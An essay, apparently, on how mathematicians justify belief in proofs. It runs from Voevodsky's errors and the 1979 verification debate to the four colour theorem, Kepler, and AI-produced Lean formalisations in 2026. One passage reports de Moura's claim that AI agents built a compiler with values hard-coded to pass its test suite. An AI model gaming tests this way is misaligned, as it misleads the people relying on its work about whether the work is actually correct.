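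Voevodsky, Suslin and Eric Friedlander avoided Bloch's lemma by relying on a paper Voevodsky wrote in 1992–93. Several groups studied this paper in seminars and used it in their own work. In 1999–2000 Voevodsky gave a series of lectures at which Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not be fixed as stated. He proved a weaker lemma that was enough for all the applications, and published the corrected argument in 2006.

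Another error survived even longer. In 1989 Voevodsky and Michael Kapranov published a theorem relating two kinds of mathematical object. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument that implied their main result was false, but he couldn't say which step of their proof failed. Voevodsky stayed sure he was right until autumn 2013. Other mathematicians had enough doubts to stop using the theorem, but nobody challenged him or Kapranov about it, and Voevodsky blamed this partly on their strong reputations. If either side had produced a formal proof, the disagreement need not have lasted fifteen years.

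De Millo and colleagues could point out that people found all of these mistakes, and that the applications of the faulty lemma survived. But Voevodsky's experience weakens a kind of evidence they valued highly, use by other mathematicians. About six years of seminars and further research had failed to expose the lemma. In his view, people rarely read a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know are sound. He chose these cases because they had frightened him, so we can't infer from them how common such errors are.

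Fear of undetected mistakes also limited what Voevodsky was willing to study. He had begun exploring "2-theories", in which even a single formula could be a three-dimensional diagram. A rigorous account would have been enormous and very hard to read, and he couldn't see who would catch his mistakes. He largely gave up following his curiosity and turned to the foundations that a usable proof assistant would need. By 2014 he was doing his mathematics in a proof assistant and no longer worried at home about errors. In *Univalent Foundations*, his slides for a lecture that March, Voevodsky (2014) predicted that proof assistants would become the norm and regretted the "misery" that mistakes and self-checking would cause until then.

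Thomas Hales was one of the few mathematicians who had kept working on formal proof in those years. Three days after OpenAI's release, while mathematicians were discussing what they valued in their subject, he gave his own answer in a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). To him, the most important things are the consistency of mathematics and "its unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". This priority differs from Thurston's emphasis on understanding because it takes into account people who never read proofs. An engineer who uses a theorem to design an aircraft gains nothing from the elegance of its proof, but can be badly hurt if the theorem is false.

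Kevin Buzzard came to Lean through Hales. In Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2022), he recalled a talk in Cambridge at which Hales proposed a database of mathematical theorems, stated precisely in a proof assistant but without proofs. Including the proofs seemed inconceivable because mathematicians had been producing them for 2,000 years. When asked which software he would use, Hales named Lean, which Buzzard had never heard of.

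The obstacle in that story was labour, and AI has since removed much of it. People needed about 20 work-years to formalise Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which ran to some 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an autoformalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem that produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Line counts overstate how much AI systems accomplish, because these systems tend to be wordy. Hales mentions a sphere-packing proof of about 500,000 lines that shrank to 200,000 after pruning. Even so, the difference in time is very large. A project also launched in September 2026 aims to formalise all known mathematics, including proofs.

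### From expensive proofs of programs to cheap ones

Lamport's 1979 letter was as much about programs as about theorems. The issue that contained De Millo and colleagues' paper also included the ACM's policy on publishing algorithms, which had two pages of rules about Fortran dialects, indentation and comments but didn't require authors to show that their programs were correct. Lamport compared programmers who only test their work to geometers before Euclid, who could only try a theorem on a few diagrams. He thought a program that hadn't been shown to be correct was like a conjecture, which has to be exceptionally interesting to deserve publication.

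Lamport wanted programmers to convince their readers as mathematicians convince one another, and wasn't demanding machine-checked proofs. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), he complained that the journal had published it as a rebuttal and nobody had recognised it as a plea to change the policy.

Maurer defended verification against the objection that nobody would read a verification. He replied that nobody reads the output of a compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions. Programmers once did this translation by hand, and resisted compilers for much the same reasons. He also rejected the claim that verifying a large program is hopeless. A program divided into a main part and *n* subroutines needs *n* + 1 proofs, and each can rely on what the others establish. A careful change to one subroutine leaves most of the proofs intact.

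Maurer even described a verification that people found worth discussing. A colleague couldn't explain why an eleven-line program for sorting 100 numbers always stops, since its position in the list, I, moves both up and down. Maurer was a mile along the interstate when he thought of a proof, and he rushed back to share it. The proof uses the quantity 2U − I + 99, where U is the number of pairs that are out of order. If the program swaps nothing, I rises by 1 and the quantity falls by 1. If it swaps two neighbours, U falls by 1, which lowers the quantity by 2, and the change in I adds back at most 1. So the quantity falls on every pass. Since it is a whole number that never goes below zero, the program must stop.

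De Millo and colleagues replied that Maurer had supported their argument. He could enjoy thinking about this program because it was compact and clean, they said, but nobody would think that way about a report writer in a company's accounting software, which is valuable but very boring. They were probably right about what programmers enjoy, but this is a good reason to want mechanical checking, because a human reader's attention is most likely to fail on boring code.

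They had the stronger argument about evidence and cost. In 1979 there was no objective evidence that verification worked as well as ordinary testing. Maurer himself estimated that proving a two-page cheque-writing program correct would cost about $10,000, and admitted that it wasn't worth the money.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean and has an interest in its success, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that AI has made formal verification both more necessary and more feasible. AI produces so much code that people stop reading it. He quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who admitted to accepting every change an AI system proposed without looking. Human review was fallible even before AI increased the pace, and Heartbleed, a bug in the widely used security library OpenSSL, survived two years of it. But the same AI systems can also write proofs,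 and the cost of writing proofs had kept verification out of ordinary software. The computer scientist Kleppmann had already forecast in *Prediction* (2025) that AI would make formal verification mainstream.

A proof covers every input, including those nobody thought to test. De Moura considers more tests a poor substitute for proof, because a system can learn to pass them without doing the job. He cites a 100,000-line compiler that AI agents built for Anthropic in two weeks, which he says contains values hard-coded to satisfy its test suite.

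His main evidence is an experiment by Kim Morrison of the Lean organisation. Claude, with minimal human guidance, rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean, and the new version passed the library's existing tests. Claude then proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data, at every compression level, for files smaller than 2³⁰ bytes, or about a gigabyte. The size limit came from how Claude built the proof. A faster version, with a proof that it matches the first, was still in progress when de Moura wrote.

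A proof prevents cheating only on what its specification covers, so De Moura's conclusion that "a proof cannot be gamed" is too strong. A "compressor" that returned its input unchanged, paired with a decompressor that did the same, would satisfy this theorem, which doesn't require the output to be smaller or to be in a format that other software can open. The project still depends partly on its test suite for evidence about the format.

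Joshua Turner had made a related objection in 1979. He wrote that a machine-readable specification is itself a program, so a verifier can only show that two programs agree, and both may be wrong. De Millo and colleagues sharpened this objection by asking why anyone would write the program at all if writing the specification is less error-prone. De Moura has a good answer, which is that the program can be faster. A programmer can write a simple, slow version that is obviously correct and use it as the specification, while an AI system writes a fast version and proves that the two always give the same result. This works well for compression or sorting, but less well for a payroll system with thousands of special rates, where even the slow version would be long and full of exceptions.

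### What the view does not claim

Lean's editor shows a blue double tick beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. According to the Lean manual, this means that the proof follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The tick is the same for 1 + 1 = 2 as for Fermat's Last Theorem, so it doesn't show which is interesting.

A careful defender of mechanical checking need not dismiss informal proofs. Maurer thought that strict logical deduction should come last, after people understood the theorem and its proof informally. AI systems can now produce the strict deduction first, before anyone has that informal understanding.

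The view also leaves open whether the specification is right. Maurer distinguished program correctness, meaning that a program meets its specification, from specification correctness, meaning that the specification describes what users want. Only the first can be proved. He expected the remaining bugs in verified programs to resemble a union's work-to-rule, in which staff follow every instruction literally. For example, a program might mail a cheque for $0.00 because its specification didn't rule that out.

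These bugs may be the expensive ones. Richard Hill's letter cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, whose staff spent 48% of their hours maintaining and enhancing existing systems. Of that time, 17% went to emergency fixes and routine debugging, and 40% went to enhancements for users. A proof that a program met its original specification would have saved none of the work of changing what the program was supposed to do.

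Paulson considers wrong definitions and statements the most important remaining worry. He thinks the danger is smaller in mathematics, where the definitions usually exist already, than in fields such as computer security, where he has seen researchers choose a dubious model that favours the result they want. Partly for this reason, he wants formal proofs that people can read, with the intermediate claims written out. If a definition is wrong, the proof may not proceed as a reader expects, and the reader may notice an error that the kernel would accept.

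## Two positions in between: dividing the work, and trusting a track record

One way out of the dispute is to divide the work. If wrong statements and definitions are the main danger left after a machine check, people can check those and leave the proof steps to the machine. Another way out is to judge a source by how often it turns out to be right, regardless of whether people or machines did the checking.

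### Is it a theorem, and which theorem is it?

In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) imagined giving someone a set of computer files said to contain a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A program can check whether the files contain a derivation that follows the rules of a particular logic. The recipient must also decide whether the formula at the end means what people mean by Fermat's Last Theorem, which no program can check because it requires comparing a formula with an informal idea.

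To check the derivation, Pollack recommended a small independent checker, as de Bruijn's criterion calls for. The recipient then believes the proof because they understand the checker, much as a journal reader believes a proof because they understand its steps. This saves effort only if the checker is shorter than the proofs. Pollack recalled a remark by J Moore, one of the creators of the prover NQTHM, that its code was longer than all the proofs it had checked until Natarajan Shankar used it to prove Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Until then, a sceptic would have had less to read by going through the proofs themselves.

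To find out what the derivation proves, the recipient needs to read only the final formula, any unproved assumptions, and every definition the formula uses, directly or indirectly. In the Lean theorem about odd numbers, for example, a reader needs the lines before `:= by` and the meanings of `Int`, `∃` and the arithmetic symbols, but doesn't need to know how `omega` works.

Pollack also described an often overlooked gap: people read a statement on a screen, while the checker works on an internal version of it. If a file made "+" stand for multiplication, a checker would accept "2 + 3 = 6", and a subtler change could deceive a reader completely. He therefore wanted checkers to support a simple official notation for printing statements.

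Pollack agreed with De Millo, Lipton and Perlis that mathematicians gain confidence through a social process, but argued that formal proofs can go through one too. Different people can check the same formal proof with different programs on different computers, and discuss what the proved statement means. He conceded that anyone who relies on a computer also relies on physics, and therefore on empirical knowledge, in a way that someone who reads a proof does not.

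Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, also tried to reconcile the two sides. They thought the social side of mathematics was undeniable and that formal verification was "not antithetical to it". To them, a proof is both a certificate that a statement is true and a message that explains why. They wanted to leave the certificate to computers and the message to people.

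Asperti and colleagues didn't want the checker to decide what counts as mathematics. Passing a check doesn't make a proof worth publishing, and mathematicians would lose a source of new ideas if they threw out every argument that failed. They preferred to use proof assistants as programmers use type checkers, to find mismatches in code while they are still writing it. They also hoped for a wiki of mathematics where people who had never used a proof assistant would write the theorems and list the results that each one depends on. Users of proof assistants would fill in the formal details, and the writers would revise if this revealed problems. Formal checking would then support the older social process by giving people more to correct together. The obstacle was labour, since Hales estimated a week's work for each page of a textbook.

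One of their arguments has become more relevant now that AI systems write proofs. Asperti and colleagues point out that someone who gives a program a problem can't be sure it understood the problem, but that this doesn't matter if they can check the answer. If a language model reports that 8,051 = 83 × 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers. Similarly, people can check a formal proof against their own statement of the theorem, however the system that wrote the proof interpreted it.

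People still have to decide which theorem they want proved. *Why Correct Answers Are Not Enough* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that plans public services for several districts, with a machine-checked proof that no permitted plan costs less. Residents of some districts object that they would have to wait far too long. The proof is correct but doesn't resolve their objection, which is about the requirements. Mathematicians can add a maximum waiting time and check whether any plan satisfies it, but somebody has to decide what that maximum should be.

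### When the statement itself is too long to read

Pollack assumed that people can read a theorem's statement however long its proof is. This is true of Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes one line to state once the reader has definitions of whole numbers, addition and powers. Pollack expected shared libraries to supply such definitions, and thought wide use would give people confidence in them. Mathlib now supplies them for much of mathematics, so the statement of a new theorem about familiar objects adds only a few lines to what people have already read.

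Even a short statement needs a reader who knows the subject. In *Discussion*, a thread on the Lean forum, Buzzard, Rute and colleagues (2025) debated what to do with AI-written projects. One contributor, the former Apple engineer Eric Vergo, had spent about 100 hours prompting Claude Code to write more than 3,000 lines of Lean about Chebyshev polynomials. The code compiled, but Vergo couldn't tell whether the main theorem was what it seemed to be, since some of the mathematics was new to him. Kim Morrison proposed counting such projects only if the main statement is in its own file, which imports nothing outside Mathlib. If a project needed new definitions, Morrison wanted a person to submit them to Mathlib before anyone considered the AI-written proof.

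The division of labour depends on keeping the new part of the statement short, as Morrison's rule does. Thousands of lines of new definitions would be as dull as a long proof and as easy to misread, so De Millo and colleagues' complaint that nobody will read a verification would apply to the statement.

Machines can take over some of the reading. People can ask for proofs of consequences that the definitions should have. They can also write the same definition twice and ask for a proof that the versions agree, as Pollack suggested for concepts with several possible formalisations. For sorting, one person might list the requirements and another might use a slow, simple sorting program as the specification. If the first person forgets to require that the output contain the same items as the input, the versions disagree and the proof fails. But this won't catch a mistake that both people make,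 such as sorting from smallest to largest when the customer wanted the reverse.

So the division of labour works for very long proofs, but only if their statements add no more than a modest amount to what people have already read and used. If a specification has thousands of new lines, most people will have to trust whoever wrote or reviewed it.

### Taking someone's word for it

Mathematicians relied on trust long before they had computers. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the philosopher David Hume observed that no mathematician has complete confidence in a result on first discovering it. Their confidence grows each time they go over the proof, more so when their friends approve, and is greatest when the learned world agrees. Hume concluded that even a proof gives people only probability, because they sometimes make mistakes in reasoning.

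He then argued that any estimate of one's own reliability is also uncertain and needs a further correction, and so on until no confidence is left. This last step doesn't follow. If someone who thinks they are right 90% of the time is equally likely to be right 85% or 95% of the time, the estimate is still 90%.

The philosopher John Hardwig extended the point from confidence to knowledge in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work, so each had to trust the others. Hardwig concluded that relying on an expert is sometimes more rational than thinking for oneself. Mathematicians are in a similar position when they use a theorem from a field they don't know. *Why do we believe theorems?* (2014) notes that they often have no access to a proof.

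If acceptance is always testimony, then a referee's report, a famous author's name and a passed Lean check differ only in how often they are wrong. Benjamin Friedman partly agrees. He wrote on Proofs and Prompts in November 2026 that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't say that he knows a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. He illustrates this experience with an example from the mathematician David Bessis. Someone who tries to picture a straight line meeting a circle at three points will fail, and failing convinces them that it can meet the circle at two points at most.

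De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, think that a proof offers more than testimony. Mathematicians trust one another in practice, but in principle anyone can check a proof alone, so it gives them a reason to believe the result that doesn't depend on anybody's word. In September they had already accepted that a Lean proof secures certainty, so they object to the kind of reason such a proof gives people, not to how strong that reason is.

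In *When is a computer proof a proof?*, Paulson (2023) objects to letting acceptance replace checking. He discusses a paper that counts a proof as convincing if mathematicians accept it, even if they can't survey it themselves, and writes that this sounds like "justification by faith".

A passed Lean check combines elements of both positions. After Alpöge published the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the astrophysicist Angela Collier joked online about a 250,000-page proof that nobody could check. In *When science communicators spread misinformation*, the blogger sunshowers (2026) replied that people can check it, because a formal system separates checking that a result is valid from understanding it. Readers therefore don't have to take Alpöge's or Claude's word for the theorem, but they do have to rely on Lean, and most of them rely on other people's judgement of Lean.

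### Is the computer a witness or a tool?

Philosophers first took up this question over the four colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in the 1970s with a computer that checked 1,834 cases. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that anyone who accepts the theorem also relies on the premise that carefully written programs reliably give true results. Only experience can support that premise, so he thought mathematics had begun to use experiments.

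Tyler Burge disagreed in 1998. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) explains and defends his argument, which starts from memory. A mathematician halfway through a proof remembers proving a lemma that morning and uses it. They don't test their memory first, and the paper they write contains no premise about how reliable their memory is. Burge thinks people may rely on memory unless they have a reason to doubt it. Malmgren's *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* describes Burge's similar view of learning from others, that hearing a claim, like remembering one, keeps it available for use without adding to its justification.

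Appel and Haken could rely on their program in the same way, because it did what they would have done by hand, only faster. They could in principle say at any moment which case it was checking and how. Building a working computer required experiments, but Appel and Haken inferred the theorem from the calculation, not the experiments. If they had learned that the computer was faulty, they would have lost their justification.

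Burge's argument fits Lean's kernel well, since a patient logician could follow the same rules by hand. It conflicts with Pollack's concession that machine-checked mathematics depends on physics. But they disagree about how to classify belief in a machine-checked result, which makes little difference to how confident anyone should be, since evidence of a faulty chip would weaken that confidence on either account.

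### What a reader can get from the text alone

In papers from 1997 and 2002, the philosopher Don Fallis argued on grounds of reliability that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason to reject probabilistic proofs. These proofs use random choices and have a small, known chance of error. The standard example is a test for prime numbers.

A randomized test can check whether an odd number n is prime. It writes n − 1 as a power of 2 times an odd number d, picks a random number a from 1 to n − 1, and finds the remainder when aᵈ is divided by n. The number n passes if this remainder is 1 or n − 1, or if repeated squaring produces the remainder n − 1 before the exponent reaches n − 1. A prime always passes. If n is not prime, at most a quarter of the choices of a let it pass. Its chance of passing twenty independent rounds is therefore less than one in a trillion, far lower than the chance that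 a mathematician has made a mistake in an ordinary proof.

Kenny Easwaran replied in 2009 that a proof must be transferable, meaning that an expert can be convinced by considering its steps, without trusting the author. A written record of the prime test fails this condition because the reader can't see whether the choices were random.

If n = 25, then n − 1 = 24 = 2³ × 3, so d is 3. If a is 7, then 7³ = 343, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 25, and 18² = 324, which leaves 24. So 25 passes, although it is 5 × 5. Of the 24 possible choices of a, only 1, 7, 18 and 24 let it pass. An honest tester would probably soon pick one of the others and find that 25 is not prime, but a dishonest one could list these four and report that 25 had passed every round. Pollack had made the same point in 1997, when he said that he might believe a probabilistic proof if he tossed the coin himself,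 but that somebody could fake a written list of tosses.

A Lean proof doesn't give its author this opportunity, because the kernel checks the finished file regardless of how the author chose the steps. Taken literally, Easwaran's condition still excludes a proof of 17 million lines, since no expert will become convinced by considering each step. But such a proof serves much of the condition's purpose, because readers have to trust the checker rather than the author, and they can replace the checker with another one.

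### Can a good record replace an argument?

Duede and Davey imagine a neural network that has learned to tell whether a graph, a set of points joined by lines, can be coloured with four colours so that joined points always differ. It answers only "true" or "false", without any argument that people can follow, and has never misclassified a graph. It now reports that every graph on Appel and Haken's list can be coloured this way. Nobody knows what procedure it follows, so it isn't doing anyone's reasoning for them and Burge's defence doesn't apply. Burge had considered a human version, a genius whose explanations nobody understands. A strong record gives others inductive grounds for believing the genius, but Duede and Davey deny that this amounts to mathematical knowledge.

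Crooked Timber (2026) points out that human minds, too, are often opaque to each other. But mathematicians usually ask to be believed because of their arguments, not because of how their minds work. In the Lean forum thread, the mathematician Emily Riehl said that there is more evidence for a human proof than appears in the paper. Authors can often supply missing steps, and the theorem is often true even when the written proof contains a mistake. She wants a higher standard for AI-written text. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, she wrote that she will never trust a language model's proof that she can't verify herself, and recommended proof assistants as a way to decide which proofs to trust.

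A good track record is some evidence that a system's new answers are right. If a system has given 300 correct answers and no wrong ones, and new questions resemble the old ones, its error rate is below 1% at the 95% confidence level. That may be enough to decide which conjecture to work on. But mathematicians build on one another's results. If a theorem depends on 100 results, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that they are all right is about 37%.

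New questions may also be harder than the old ones. People can score a system only on questions they can settle some other way, and they most want its help with the rest. A track record also depends on someone having checked the earlier answers, by reading or by machine, so it can't replace both kinds of checking.

Asking several AI systems to check an argument is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because their errors are not independent. Three models that each miss a tenth of all wrong arguments would all miss only one in a thousand if their errors were independent, but one in ten if they missed the same ones. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes giving promising arguments to two or three other models and asking them what is wrong. Their objections often save him time, but he writes that their agreement "is not a vote that settles the matter", and he reads the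 argument himself.

In *Verification Is Not Knowledge*, Hullman (2026) recalls Tao's thought experiment about an AI-generated cancer treatment. The treatment has a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a phase 3 trial, but nobody understands how the system found it. Critics replied that a patient with stage 4 cancer would of course welcome it. They are right about the patient, but the example doesn't show that a track record can replace understanding, because the trial tested this particular treatment, whereas a track record only covers a system's earlier answers. The trial's closest equivalent in mathematics is a check of the particular proof.

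Duede and Davey recommend this. If the AI system also produces a formal proof, people can run a transparent checker on it and gain mathematical knowledge, even if they can't understand the system or follow the proof. A good track record alone justifies betting that the theorem is true, but not calling it proved.

### The positions side by side

The positions divide most sharply over what people may leave unread.

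| Position | What justifies belief | What people must read | What they may leave unread | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance by people (DeMillo and Lipton) | A community has criticised, explained and reused the proof | The argument | Results that don't deserve their attention | The community accepts a flawed proof, or nobody can explain the proof |
| Mechanical checking (Hales) | Every step follows fixed rules, and a checker confirms it | The rules and the checker | The derivation | The checker accepts a proof of something false |
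| Division of labour (Pollack, Asperti and colleagues) | The proof passes the check, and people judge the statement faithful | The statement, its assumptions and its definitions | The derivation and the lemmas inside it | A correct proof of the wrong statement |
| Track record (Hardwig, Fallis) | The source or method is rarely wrong | Evidence of its reliability | The argument | Errors are more common than the evidence suggested |
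| Transferability (Easwaran) | The steps would convince any expert who considered them | The text of the proof | The author's credentials | The reader has to take the author's word for a step |

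## How mathematicians came to accept computer-assisted proofs

Since 1976, mathematicians have had to judge several important proofs that nobody could check by reading alone. They reread some, rewrote others and used machines to check others. Their choices show which of the positions above they follow in practice.

### The four colour theorem

Every later proof of the four colour theorem builds on Kempe's method of 1879. He imagined the smallest map that needs five colours. Euler's formula implies that some country on it has at most five neighbours. Removing that country leaves a smaller map, so four colours are enough to colour it. Kempe then tried to recolour that map so that one colour would be free for the missing country.

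Suppose the missing country has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in order around it. The red neighbour belongs to a chain of connected red and green countries. If this chain doesn't include the green neighbour, swapping red and green along it turns the red neighbour green and frees red for the missing country. If the chain does include the green neighbour, it separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow along the blue neighbour's chain frees blue. For a country with five neighbours, Kempe made two swaps at once. In 1890 Heawood showed that each swap can be harmless on its own while the two together give adjacent countries the same colour.

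Peter Guthrie Tait published a different proof in 1880, and it also stood for eleven years before Julius Petersen found a gap in it. Both proofs were faulty, though the theorem turned out to be true.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken kept Kempe's plan but used a list of 1,834 configurations, or small clusters of countries, in place of the country with five neighbours. They had to show that every map contains at least one cluster from the list, and that none of the clusters can occur in a smallest map that needs five colours. They did most of the first part by hand, with help from their families, in hundreds of pages of diagrams. A computer did the second part in about 1,200 hours.

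Robin Wilson's history *Four Colours Suffice* describes a lecture at Berkeley in which Haken's son Armin presented the proof. Listeners over forty distrusted the computing, while those under forty distrusted the 700 pages of hand calculation. The younger listeners' doubts were better founded, since Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, found a significant error when he checked about 40% of the hand-made part for a 1981 thesis. Appel and Haken repaired the error and published a corrected version of the proof as a 741-page book in 1989.

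Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the four-color theorem meant changing the concept of proof, because its computer-assisted proof isn't surveyable. A mathematician can't go through it from beginning to end, as with a traditional proof. He compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian genius whose colleagues start to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people check whether they have a proof, so a new way of surveying does not change the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that long hand calculations had always required trust in whoever did them. Simon is also a poor analogy for the computer, because other people could write their own program for the same job and compare results, but nobody could reproduce Simon's genius to check his.

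Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read Appel and Haken's proof in the 1990s, but soon gave up and decided it would be more fun to find their own. The proof they published in 1997 follows the same plan with 633 configurations. It uses 32 rules to show that every map contains one of them, compared with more than 300 in Appel and Haken's proof. A computer can check both halves, including the half that had contained the error Schmidt found. They conceded that no person would ever verify every step. But they thought the same computer error was very unlikely to occur on every machine and compiler they used, and much less likely than a human error in checking so many cases.

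Georges Gonthier finished a formal proof of the theorem in Coq in 2005, based on the 1997 proof. He wrote the case-checking program inside the proof assistant, proved it correct and ran it there, so readers no longer had to trust a separate program. Few mathematicians still doubted the theorem by then, since the 1997 proof had removed most of the grounds for doubt. Gonthier's work probably did more for the reputation of proof assistants than for confidence in the theorem.

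### The Kepler conjecture

No simpler proof followed Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. Johannes Kepler proposed in 1611 that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18 of it, or about 74%. Hales reduced this question about infinitely many spheres to one about the small clusters that can surround a single sphere. He then used computer calculations to rule out thousands of possible clusters by bounding the density of each. In 1998, with help from his student Samuel Ferguson, he submitted about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data to the *Annals of Mathematics*.

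The journal assigned twelve referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth, who ran a seminar on the proof. After about four years they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't certify it. Robert MacPherson, the editor, wrote to Hales that "they have run out of energy to devote to the problem". They had found no serious error, but the text depended on calculations nobody could redo by hand.

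The editors considered printing the paper with a note that the referees had been unable to check all of it. The *Annals* published a shortened version of the human-written argument in 2005, and *Discrete & Computational Geometry* published the full proof the next year. The *Annals* therefore vouched for the part that referees could read and left readers to judge the rest.

Hales had begun the Flyspeck project in 2003 to produce a formal proof. He and his collaborators reorganised the argument as they worked, and in 2010 they published a list of errors in the original proof, none of them fatal. They finished in August 2014, after about 20 work-years. Checking the inequalities alone took about 5,000 hours of processor time.

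People still had to inspect how the result combined work from two proof assistants. The team used HOL Light for most of the proof and Isabelle for listing the possible clusters. The final HOL Light theorem takes the Isabelle result as an assumption, which somebody had to translate between the two systems by hand. However, the statement to compare is short, far less than the gigabytes the referees had faced.

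### A proof without a computer at its heart

Mathematicians have also accepted an unreadable proof written by people. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry, which play a role like that of prime numbers in arithmetic. It contains several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. Computers helped construct a few of the sporadic groups, but the proof that the list is complete is ordinary prose, filling more than 10,000 pages in several hundred papers by about a hundred authors.

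Daniel Gorenstein, who had organised much of the work on classifying the finite simple groups, announced in the early 1980s that the classification was complete. He believed that Geoffrey Mason had dealt with the quasithin groups, one of the main cases. Mason had written about 800 pages on them, but the manuscript was unfinished and he never published it. Specialists knew this, but other mathematicians went on using the classification in their own theorems. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with two volumes of more than 1,200 pages. In 2008 Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon dealt with a smaller case that everyone had overlooked.

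Aschbacher thought the proof of the classification of finite simple groups was so long that it was certain to contain errors, but that any single error would almost certainly be easy to fix, so the theorem was very probably right. The theorem may well be correct, but his argument isn't enough to show it. If the proof contains a thousand errors, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, there is a serious risk that at least one is. Better evidence is that group theorists have used the theorem's list of groups for decades and never found a finite simple group that isn't on it.

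Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Solomon set out to rewrite the whole proof in one place. The first volume appeared in 1994, after Gorenstein's death, and the tenth in 2023. Only a small number of people, most of them retired or close to it, understand the argument well enough to continue the work. Tymoczko's complaint about surveyability applies to this proof at least as well as to Appel and Haken's, yet this proof caused no comparable philosophical alarm, which suggests that mathematicians minded the use of a computer more than the length.

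### An expert asks for a check

Peter Scholze, who already had a Fields Medal, worked with Dustin Clausen to develop "liquid" vector spaces, a way to bring the continuous quantities of analysis into algebra. The theory depended on one technical theorem, and Scholze spent much of 2019 on its proof. Other people were inclined to trust the proof, but Scholze doubted it. In December 2020 he published a challenge on Buzzard's blog, asking for a formal proof.

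Scholze gave reasons that would apply to many important lemmas. The theorem was fundamental to everything he wanted to build, so "being 99.9% sure is not enough", a stricter standard than the 99% certainty that Hales's referees had offered as reassurance. Others would probably use the theorem without reading the proof, so a mistake might never be found. Study groups were working through the theory, but he doubted that many had gone through this argument in detail.

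Johan Commelin led a group that formalised the theorem in Lean. Within six months they had checked the part that worried Scholze most, and they finished the rest in July 2022. They found only small imprecisions. They also changed the proof after Commelin discovered that a simpler construction could replace one of the advanced tools it used. Scholze said he had been unable to keep all the objects in his head at once, and that Lean had helped people work through the proof. Explaining the argument to the group also taught him why it worked.

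So the project ended one man's doubt about correctness and improved several people's understanding. The kernel contributed only to the first, because the understanding came from eighteen months of conversation among the people formalising the proof. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, notes that the well-known Lean projects of this period needed teams of volunteers to fill in details. When an AI system formalises a proof overnight, people no longer have to do that work, and most of those conversations don't happen.

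### The unit distance problem

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, a problem that Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls both simple to explain and mathematically deep. Erdős knew that a suitable grid gives slightly more than n pairs. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that for large n the count stays below n raised to any fixed power above 1, such as 1.01 or 1.001. The model found arrangements in which the count exceeds n raised to one such power.

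Nine outside mathematicians verified this proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026). OpenAI published comments from experts along with the result, and *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* (Scientific American) reports that the experts called the method "clever" and "elegant". Timothy Gowers wrote that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to deserving a place in a top journal. OpenAI had solicited these comments, but the mathematicians were staking their reputations on a proof that any competitor could read.

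Kevin Buzzard's first question about the AI-written paper was whether anyone had formalised it, and nobody had. He writes in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026) that on 26 May he heard from the company Logical Intelligence, whose system had translated the entire paper into Lean. Buzzard and his colleague Thomas Browning looked at the code and found that it assumed a deep theorem of number theory without proving it. The counterexample exists if that theorem holds, and the theorem takes more than a hundred pages to prove.

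On 26 June Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a version without the assumption. Over three weeks he had steered ChatGPT to produce 1.2 million lines of Lean, including number theory theorems whose formalisation Buzzard had considered a fantasy the year before. Mathlib had 2.3 million lines after nine years. Nobody had doubted the hundred-page theorem, so the second formalisation changed Buzzard's view of AI systems more than it changed anyone's view of Erdős's problem.

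By July, Buzzard no longer started by reading the proof. A correspondent sent him twelve pages by an AI model that answered a question Alexander Grothendieck had asked sixty years earlier. In an ordinary group with four elements, combining four copies of any element gives the identity. Grothendieck wanted to know whether the same rule holds for group schemes, the corresponding objects in algebraic geometry, and the pages gave a counterexample. Buzzard refused to read them and asked for a proof in Lean, which arrived four hours later. He scanned its 1,076 lines for anything that might damage his computer. Then he compiled the code and confirmed that the statement used only concepts from Mathlib and was the intended one. The check took under five minutes and convinced him.

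One reason he refused was that he had recently read an AI-written exposition on the same subject and missed a false claim in it. A formalisation tool then refuted the claim with an explicit counterexample.

### The Riemann hypothesis

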